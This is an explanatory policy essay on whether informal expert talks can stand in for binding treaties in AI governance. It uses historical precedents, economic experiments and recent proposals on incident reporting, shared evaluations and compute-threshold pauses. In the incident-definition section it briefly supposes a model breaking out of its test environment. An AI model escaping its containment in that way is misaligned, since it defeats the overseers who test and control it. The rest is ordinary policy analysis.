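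Negotiators still choose binding agreements for some problems. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists several reasons, including the wish to use domestic courts and to damage a partner's reputation if it cheats. Binding and non-binding agreements therefore deal with different problems, so simply comparing their success rates would be misleading. Some agreements are also hard to classify. The United States regarded the Iran deal as non-binding, for example, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

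### When promises hold without penalties

Separating the effect of a promise from that of the problem it addresses would require assigning problems at random. This is impossible with governments, but economists can do it with students. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in 40 groups of ten.

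Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost every player a further sum. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, knowing that neither was binding.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In other versions, after the students had bought their chips, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

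| What the students knew | Chips pledged (group average) | Chips bought (group average) | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they pledged slightly more and bought about half as much. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference.

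The payoffs explain why. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players are buying 135 chips between them. The tenth can buy the missing 15 for €6 and avoid a loss of €15, so keeping the promise is worthwhile. If the threshold is instead uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the group, the game is now a prisoner's dilemma, which pledges do little to solve.

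In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed up to a certain amount of uncertainty and fail beyond it, and a further experiment strongly supported this. The dividing line can be calculated from the payoffs of the 2012 game. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *W* chips, an extra chip is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds €1 only if *W* is below about 16. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, *W* could be as high as about 158.

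For AI, this suggests that a non-binding limit could hold if governments agreed on roughly where the danger begins, or if they all feared an enormous loss. Neither condition is met at present. Proposed AI treaties set very different compute thresholds, and nobody knows whether any of them marks the point at which a model becomes catastrophic. Each developer can therefore assume that one more training run will probably be safe.

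Even in the version of the experiment with a known threshold and loss, two groups failed, each because a single student bought far fewer chips than pledged. A small group of AI developers would be just as vulnerable if one of them broke its commitment.

### Does public criticism help?

Many AI commitments rely on publicity. For instance, companies publish safety frameworks and outsiders criticise them. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested something similar in a game with an uncertain threshold, played by 195 students in groups of five. In some versions, the students graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6, but the grades didn't affect anyone's earnings.

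*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports that grading raised the groups' targets and pledges but had less effect on what students contributed. Grading worked best when students knew that the grades would come at the end. Contributions were then 19% higher than without grading, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. If the catastrophe were real, that reduction would be well worth having, but most of the danger would remain.

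Students also gave themselves better grades than their peers gave them. High pledges were necessary for high contributions, but some students pledged a lot and gave little. This is a reason to review AI developers on what they have done, both before and after a model's release.

These games have the same limits as Charness's experiment with students. The players also had little chance to retaliate because they played the real game only once. None of the games included a binding agreement, so they show when promises fail but not that a treaty would succeed.

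Barrett and Dannenberg point to treaties that made cooperation worthwhile for each country. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so a country could lose more by staying out than it saved. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships set technical standards for oil tankers, and the more countries adopted them, the more each gained by doing so. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would put similar pressure on countries outside it.

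### Pugwash and the test ban

Statistics and games don't show how informal and formal work fit together, which is easier to see in individual cases. The four cases below are all well known because they produced results, and many informal efforts that achieved nothing have probably left little record.

The first Pugwash conference met in Nova Scotia in July 1957, while American, Soviet and British nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. A test ban had wide public support, but the governments couldn't agree on how to verify it. In 1958 they sent scientists to an official conference in Geneva, where the scientists concluded that about 180 control posts could detect most explosions above five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the scientists had estimated, and the governments then argued about inspections for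 years.

At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors without foreign staff on site. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President John F. Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year. But the Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the plan for a complete test ban collapsed. No private meeting on AI has yet been linked so clearly to a government's offer.

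The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside, so the treaty needed neither inspectors nor black boxes. The black boxes, the best-documented Pugwash proposal, were meant for checking a ban on underground tests, which the treaty left out. The conferences may still have helped by giving scientists who advised each side years of practice in discussing verification, though the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout probably mattered more.

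Before the treaty, the three powers observed an informal moratorium on all testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since the treaty took effect in October 1963. The treaty's binding form may have helped, and it gave a government considering withdrawal a formal procedure to follow, with three months' notice. But the treaty also required much less than the moratorium had. All three could keep improving their weapons through underground tests, and the two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

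France and China never signed. They went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One of their worries was that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Scientists appear to have respected the pause, although no law required it.

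About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to a level of containment. Containment included physical barriers and "biological" ones, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants advised against the most dangerous experiments. They agreed in less than four days, partly because they limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

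The recommendations lasted because a government agency took them over. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for research that it funded, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. The NIH later withdrew some funding from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the approval he needed. The agency could also revise the guidelines without a vote in Congress. It relaxed them from 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared.

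Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, although many promised to. Congress considered several bills to cover them but passed none. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including those whom funders had no power to bind.

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in the same field, did worse. It took effect in March 1975, a month after the meeting at Asilomar. It bans biological weapons but has no system of verification, and the Soviet Union, one of the three states that sponsored it, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The Soviet government faced neither inspectors nor an automatic penalty, whereas the scientists had an agency that could check on them and cut off their money. The scientists also had much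 less reason to cheat, because they lost little from a year's delay compared with what a military power thought it would lose by disarming.

### The Australia Group beside a treaty

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies through ordinary trade. Several governments introduced export controls, but their lists differed, so a buyer that one country turned away could try another. At Australia's suggestion, 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 to align their controls.

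The Australia Group still has no founding treaty. Its members, now 42 countries and the EU, agree by consensus on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment that need an export licence. They also tell each other when they refuse a sale. A member that receives a request for essentially the same sale is expected to consult the one that refused before approving it. This removes much of the incentive to make sales that another member has refused.

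The group's lists have no legal force of their own. They work because each member has its own export law, which customs officers and courts enforce. The group could start quickly because most members already had such laws or could adopt them without waiting for the rest of the world.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer. It opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, twelve years after the group's first meeting. But it does things an exporters' club can't. Its 193 parties have given up chemical weapons, and an international organisation in The Hague can send inspectors to their military sites and chemical plants. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and in 2021 the other parties suspended its voting rights.

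The two arrangements complement each other but also cause friction. Iran and some other developing countries have accepted the treaty's inspections but complain that the Australia Group restricts their access to chemicals for peaceful industry. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the group. A similar group for AI chips or model weights would be easiest to form among countries that distrust the same outsider. If that outsider were China, the group might keep some dangerous technology from spreading but also make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

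### The Basel Committee and bank capital

The Basel Committee, whose decisions have no legal force, is the strongest example of an informal body that has changed how private companies behave. Central bankers from the richest countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed owing money to banks abroad.

The committee is best known for its 1988 accord on capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks with too little capital are more likely to fail, but holding more makes lending less profitable, so each country had reason to fear that strict rules at home would help foreign banks. The accord set a common minimum of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, $4 for a $100 home mortgage and nothing for a loan to a rich country's government. More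 than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, far more than had helped write it.

This result took pressure as well as friendly discussion. In January 1987, after slow progress in the committee, American and British regulators announced a capital standard of their own. Other countries, particularly Japan, had to consider that their banks might have to meet it in New York and London anyway. The need for access to those two financial centres gave them a reason to agree, somewhat as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions give countries a reason to join.

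The Basel accord applied to a bank only once the bank's own country had written it into law or regulation. The country's regulator could then inspect the bank, order it to raise capital or close it. The Basel Committee itself can only publish assessments. In 2014 it judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with its standards, and the EU left most of the disputed provisions in place. The United States, the EU and Britain all missed the January 2023 deadline for at least part of the committee's latest package, which it agreed in 2017.

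Wide adoption also didn't make the rules adequate. Banks learned to move loans off their books or into categories with low risk weights, and many that met the standard in 2007 needed rescuing a year later. The second accord, in 2004, let large banks estimate some risks with their own models. When the committee later asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans, their estimates differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points. AI developers that test their own models and set their own limits have similar freedom to reach the answer that suits them.

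### What carries over to AI

Like some of these cases, AI has few important participants, among both developers and chip suppliers. The treaty review suggests that small negotiations do better, and the Australia Group shows that controls can work well when applied to a short list of suppliers. But the most important participants in AI include two rival powers. The regulators behind the 1987 banking deal were allies who wanted much the same rule, and no two allied governments that agree this closely on AI together control most of the world's leading developers.

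Asilomar is a weaker precedent for AI because the largest developers raise their money from investors and customers. The biologists of 1975 depended heavily on public grants, so a funding agency could turn their recommendations into rules within 16 months. A government would need other leverage over AI developers, such as public contracts, access to its market or a licence. Private banks have long needed licences, which is why an informal committee could influence them. The American institute that tests AI models relies on companies to grant it access voluntarily, so better technical standards from the network of institutes wouldn't give it a bank supervisor's powers.

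The older arrangements also covered things that change more slowly. The 1963 test ban has never needed a new definition of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and the chemicals on a control list remain dangerous for decades. A limit on training compute, by contrast, could become much less useful within a few years. The NIH guidelines and the coffee agreements are better models here, because an agency could revise the guidelines without new legislation and the coffee agreements expired on a known date.

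It's also much harder to take an inventory of software than of weapons or chemicals. Fallout from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it, and inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile and watch workers destroy it. A trained model is a set of files, and someone who deletes one copy in front of an inspector may have another elsewhere. Some of the older methods would still work for chips and data centres. But a promise to destroy a dangerous model, or not to build one, would be much harder to verify, whether or not it was in a treaty.

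## When can an informal discussion of one topic replace a formal process?

The Australia Group and the Basel Committee worked without a treaty, but national laws and regulators carried out what they agreed. Governments have few such laws for the most advanced AI. People who study AI cooperation therefore disagree about how much an informal discussion can achieve by itself.

### What people expect from informal talks

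Ebner and colleagues start from the view that informal diplomacy can lead to binding rules but can't replace them. To find out what it could do, they surveyed 17 experts, including diplomats, academics, technical specialists and people from companies and civil society, and held longer interviews. Fourteen of the 17 rated their worry about catastrophic AI risks at six or more out of ten. The experts thought cooperation was most feasible on building capacity, reporting incidents and agreeing on lists of risks, and least feasible on sharing computing power or the details of advanced models.

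The experts rated companies lowest of any group on trustworthiness, openness and similar qualities, giving them an average of 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for academics and researchers. Ebner and colleagues still want companies to take part, and recommend that they send the engineers who build the models instead of policy staff.

In Latin America, 44% of respondents rated the effectiveness of informal channels at 1 or 2 out of 5, and another 22% chose 3. These percentages would fit only nine people, in which case a single answer could shift them by 11 points. One interviewee was more positive and said dialogues had helped officials correct regulatory details they would otherwise have missed.

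The survey has other weaknesses, most of which Ebner and colleagues acknowledge. It included few women and few people from companies, and several African experts cancelled their interviews. It also records what experts consider feasible rather than what has worked. The claim that informal talks can't replace binding rules was an assumption of the project, so the survey doesn't test it.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, expect less from talks and are more content with them. Two months before the New York meeting, they proposed that American and Chinese officials regularly compare how they test models and reduce a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie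 Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach, because each government adopts a safety measure for its own reasons, whatever the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, since each already wanted to keep humans in control.

MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls, Chinese open-source models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. Officials would run the exchange, which would give it a mandate, but they would not seek a treaty or shared norms. This format seems well suited to problems that each country wants to solve at home anyway. It offers little when a country will hold back only if its rival does too, and MacCarthy and Schonander rule out such bargains. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, once the two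 sides had built some trust.

Others want that bargain to be binding. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban would cover another run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Countries that refused could face sanctions. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also want treaty-based limits but think non-binding arrangements could be "critical transitional tools" that build norms and momentum first.

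Much of this disagreement is about what governments should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a task that needs little enforcement, while Scher and colleagues propose one that needs a great deal. Both could be right about their own proposals. They disagree more directly about whether governments can safely do the easier task first.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered the risks a country takes by working with a rival on safety. Joint research could make AI more powerful everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It could also expose secrets about other technologies or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They rated four areas of research on each of these risks, using published work and their own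 judgement.

| Area of research | Makes AI more powerful everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
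| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, including standards for reporting incidents. They are the safest topic because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers have to get a model's best performance, and their techniques can also improve the model. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

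Verification tools confirm claims that a developer has already made, such as how much compute it used, so they reveal little new information about a model. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could build a hidden flaw into the tools that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

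These ratings are expert judgements, not based on measurements. They also cover only the risks of cooperation, so an area can be rated safe to discuss even if discussing it would do little to reduce the danger from AI.

### Where American and Chinese documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics on which the two countries already held similar views. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labeled 430 passages by risk or governance method. Two of them separately rated the overlap between the countries' positions as strong, moderate or weak, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

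The overlap was strong on unreliable AI systems and on how little users can find out about the systems they use. Both countries also favoured using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, academics and officials together. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, evaluations, outside audits and licensing.

Agreement among the documents was weak on privacy, liability and "input controls", meaning restrictions on data or computing power. These controls include bans on large training runs, the central measure in most proposed AI treaties. The exception was draft laws by Chinese scholars, which considered registering or licensing models according to their compute or capabilities.

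Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from criminals and other non-state groups. Standards bodies could discuss reliability, and private experts could compare compute thresholds and systems for registering models.

The American evidence is narrow and partly out of date. Of the 189 passages, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, features heavily. Siddiqui and colleagues also didn't measure how consistently different people applied the labels. Siddiqui helped lead both studies and works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, so he has a professional interest in finding topics for dialogue. The bigger problem is that governments can easily agree on paper that AI should be reliable, so the topics with strong overlap may be pleasant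 for a first meeting without being the most useful.

### Seven conditions

The conditions below are this reference's own synthesis of the theories and cases, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The job is to share information or coordinate | Each side benefits from doing its part, so nobody has to force it |
| Cheating gains little, or others can see it | Partners can rely on a promise, or respond when someone breaks it |
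| The people who matter attend or are within reach | A developer or ministry that took no part can ignore the result |
| Participants can keep the topic apart from other disputes | A quarrel over trade or Taiwan is less likely to end the work |
| Sharing reveals no dangerous capability | Governments and companies will let their experts speak |
| Someone with authority is ready to act on the result | A text changes little until an agency, company or standards body uses it |
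| The meetings recur | Participants can correct mistakes and notice who has stopped cooperating |

Whether an informal process can be enough depends largely on the type of task and the rewards for cheating. Organisers have more influence over the other conditions, since they can invite missing people, narrow the agenda or schedule another round.

Someone with authority can act on the result of an informal discussion without making the process formal, if they use powers they already have. The US National Institutes of Health did this when it attached the Asilomar recommendations to its grants.

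Recurring meetings matter partly because assurances can become outdated. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, warns that a state's aims may change once it has overwhelming power. Continued talks give the other side new evidence about those aims. They also give governments a place to negotiate commitments that require greater sacrifices.

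The conditions are matters of degree, and the entries below are judgements about American and Chinese participation in December 2026.

| Condition | Common definition of an AI incident | Shared evaluation methods | Halt to training above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or coordination | Yes | Yes, unless scores decide which models companies may release | No |
| Cheating gains little or is visible | Yes for the definition, no for the reports | Mostly | No |
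| Right people present or within reach | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Apart from other disputes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| No dangerous capability revealed | Yes | Depends on the subject | Mostly |
| Someone ready to act | Partly | Partly | No |
| Meetings recur | Yes | Yes | Possible |

### Defining an AI incident

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment and engineers stop it before it does damage. Whether this is an AI incident depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, covers "an alleged harm or near harm event", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). But *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the OECD found wide disagreement among regulators and databases about whether near misses count and whether harm must actually occur. A country with two harmful incidents, five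 near misses and three unproven allegations might therefore report 2, 7 or 10 incidents.

Experts could informally settle much of how countries define and report AI incidents. A common definition does not help one country at another's expense, and nobody has to reveal a secret to write one. They would also have a draft to start from. The OECD intends its reporting framework as a global benchmark, and the researchers Dixon and Frase have built on the OECD's definition to propose a standard report covering the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical details, the people affected and the wider context. China isn't an OECD member, so its agencies may prefer a text from a body they belong to, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

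Public databases of AI incidents could use an agreed definition immediately. But as Bucknall and colleagues point out, these databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. To learn about those, a government usually has to legally require companies to report them, which an expert group can't do.

National rules on reporting serious AI incidents already differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 such provisions in force, with deadlines too different to compare. Outside the EU and its members, no instrument in the study tied a deadline to a defined level of severity. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes an opportunity to agree on common approaches before national systems "fragment and solidify". Once countries have written different definitions into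 law, they will have to amend their rules to align them.

A legal duty to report also gives companies a reason to interpret the definition of what they must report narrowly. India's 2025 guidelines on AI try to avoid this by promising that reports to a planned national database will carry no threat of a penalty. Experts could recommend the same approach elsewhere, but only a government can make that promise.

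An informal group could therefore settle the definition without a formal process, and it could also draft the reporting form. Governments would still have to decide which companies must fill it in and what happens to those that don't.

### Shared evaluation methods

Friendly governments already compare evaluation methods through the network of AI safety institutes. American and Chinese experts would first have to learn what each side's tests measure. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, a benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents focused more on whether a model made building a weapon easier than it already was with the internet. A model that refused to name a poison but helped a chemist solve a production problem could pass the Chinese test and fail the American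 one.

Experts could discuss such differences without revealing anything dangerous. They could also work on tests in several languages, or on how to tell whether a model's training data included the answers. Developers in both countries would benefit from better methods. Free software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot also helps, because anyone can use it to run the same tests.

In some fields, the participants would have to withhold their test questions from each other. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a virus contains specialist knowledge, and a developer with bad intentions could use the score to see how close the model is to succeeding. The short list that MacCarthy and Schonander propose includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, the fields where Bucknall and colleagues worry about exposing secrets. The exchange could still work if officials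 compared procedures and withheld the most sensitive material, but it would take more care than a normal exchange of best practices.

Commercial secrets are a further obstacle. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A Chinese government institute would be unlikely to see more than the public did.

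An informal group of engineers is also not enough if governments start to use the scores to decide which models a company may release. Developers would then have a reason to train their models for the test or choose the setup that gives the best scores. Even if the group had worked well until then and could continue to improve the testing method, a regulator with inspectors and penalties would have to make companies follow it.

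### A halt to training above a threshold

A halt requires each developer to give up something valuable, as in the harder version of the two-state example, where trust alone was not enough. A developer that trained secretly during a halt could gain a far larger lead than one that skipped tests.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their AI models more capable but continue safety research. Each can break the pause in secret, and monitoring deters this only if it reveals the breach early enough for the other country to respond. The countries will pay for monitoring only while it costs no more than either gains from the pause.

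The pause becomes harder to sustain over time because both countries keep adding chips, which lets a country that cheats reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years. As the warning time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and after about 19 months that monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

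If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause would fail from the start. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and don't predict how long a real pause would last. But in the model, each country always has an incentive to advance secretly, so promises without monitoring would not hold.

Monitoring would have to find hidden data centres as well as inspect declared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre would have to be to escape detection by outsiders. Satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts of power and has unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Deliberate concealment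 would make even large sites harder to find.

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make training above a set size illegal. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. If each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days and 10²⁵ in less than ten months. Reaching 10²⁷ in the same ten months would take about 100,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

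A high threshold is therefore easier to police, but it may restrain very little. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released this year with under 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of 10²⁷ would not have stopped those models, though some were among the most capable in the world. A threshold low enough to cover them would bring hidden sites closer to being a practical way to cheat.

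Most of the other conditions aren't met either. Heads of government would have to approve a halt, and the American government opposes global rules on AI. Negotiators also couldn't separate a halt from the dispute over chips. Inspectors counting China's chips would have to ask where they came from, and Beijing would see a halt that froze America's lead as another export control. Regular meetings are possible, but they wouldn't remove any of these obstacles.

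Some developers are nonetheless discussing restraint informally. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies individually adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, and said he was eager to work on shared measures.

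Two competitors have published data that companies normally keep private, without waiting for a treaty. Publishing such data is a promising way to prepare a limit, but it would not enforce one. A limit on pretraining loss would also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

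### What experts could prepare

Before anyone can halt work, they have to define which work must stop. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for rules that would limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather restrict some harmless research than let companies avoid the rules by relabelling their work. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify most activities. American and Chinese researchers could test for such agreement at a private meeting by sorting the same list of projects separately and comparing the results.

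In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record what they use their chips for. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They think that basic records would be too easy to manipulate, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

A limit set as a share of a company's compute weakens as the company grows. If total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then after about ten months the 20% share would provide as much computing as the 66% share did at the start. Experts could find problems like this long before diplomats met.

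Companies can also disclose information before any rule requires it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. If other developers published comparable figures, negotiators would know much more about what a halt would require.

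Experts may contribute most by making verification cheaper. Bucknall and colleagues consider joint research on verification relatively safe, and in Gan's example cheaper monitoring makes a pause last much longer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that detailed proposals make conversations about an agreement more concrete, but warns that they could help people evade the agreement.

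The Cold War provides an encouraging precedent. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later, the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites in an official Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues say that this helped progress on arms control agreements. A treaty the two countries had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests took effect in 1990. Warmer relations between the governments were probably more important, but the private project had shown that Soviet officials would accept American monitors near a test site.

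### When a formal body has to take over

An informal group can keep working as long as everyone it needs is willing to cooperate. It has to hand over to a formal process once someone must comply against their own interest, inspectors need a right of entry, or the work requires state secrets. Deciding how much risk is acceptable also requires a formal body.

| Task | What an informal group can finish | When it must hand over | Who takes over |
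|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definition | Wording, a severity scale and a reporting form | When companies must report what they would rather hide | Legislatures and regulators |
| Evaluation methods | Procedures, software and comparisons of results | When scores decide whether a company may release a model, or tests involve secrets | Regulators, or governments that have agreed how to protect secrets |
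| Halt to training | Definitions, audit methods and trial inspections | Before one country stops in return for another's promise | Governments, and legislatures where new powers are necessary |

A halt would require the formal body to do more than sign the experts' draft. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify who would run the inspections, what would trigger a response to a breach or how the parties would resolve disputes. If inspectors found 5,000 undeclared chips, one government might call this a bookkeeping error and the other a secret programme, and someone would need the authority to decide whether the halt was over.

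A voluntary standard can also gain legal weight without a new treaty. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires members to base their product rules on international standards. Bucknall and colleagues write that China has used this requirement as a pretext for imposing on foreign companies standards that Chinese participants had largely promoted, although they consider such misuse an exception. Experts drafting a standard they believe is optional may therefore be writing a future legal requirement. Governments and companies that didn't take part in the drafting should have a chance to comment before a standards body adopts the text.

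Sometimes there is no obvious body to take over. Ebner and colleagues recommend a shared framework for reporting incidents, but they couldn't settle who should run it. They suggest the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with a technical mandate and broad membership, although their interviewees worried about a lack of money. Organisers should look for a recipient from the start. An official who has followed the discussion will know why the experts chose a particular wording and can warn them early if an agency has no power to use it.

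### Do talks become a reason to delay?

Governments can always delay a formal process by claiming that an issue needs more discussion, and a company that dislikes regulation may welcome the delay. MacCarthy and Schonander's plan could allow this. They would postpone red lines until the two sides trust each other more, but they set no date and don't explain how to tell when there is enough trust.

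A calculation with invented numbers shows when preparatory talks are worth the delay. Suppose a binding agreement would be useful at any time in the next 60 months, and negotiations that started now would have a 20% chance of producing one immediately. The expected protection is then 12 months. If preparatory talks raised the chance to 30% but delayed the agreement by *d* months, the expected protection would be 0.3 × (60 − *d*), which is more than 12 only if *d* is below 20. If the talks raised the chance to only 22%, a six-month delay would reduce the expected protection to about 11.9 months.

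Informal talks can run alongside negotiations without delaying them, so the objection that they cause delay applies mainly when governments would otherwise be negotiating. There is no public sign that the United States or China was ready to negotiate a halt to AI training but held back because experts were still talking. A formal mandate does not prevent delay either, as the long talks on autonomous weapons show.

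Informal talks could still cause delay indirectly, by making voters or legislators think that someone is dealing with the problem. This is hard to measure, but organisers can make it less likely by setting a date for a draft, naming the official who will receive it and publishing a list of what the experts couldn't resolve. If a group defining AI incidents had no text after a year, governments should go ahead without it.

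Governments shouldn't wait for experts to finish their work before opening negotiations on a halt, because experts can improve inspection methods while diplomats argue about who must stop and for how long. Governments also have a reason to start the expert work now. In Gan's model, a pause can hold for only a limited number of months, and designing the inspections after it started would use up some of them.
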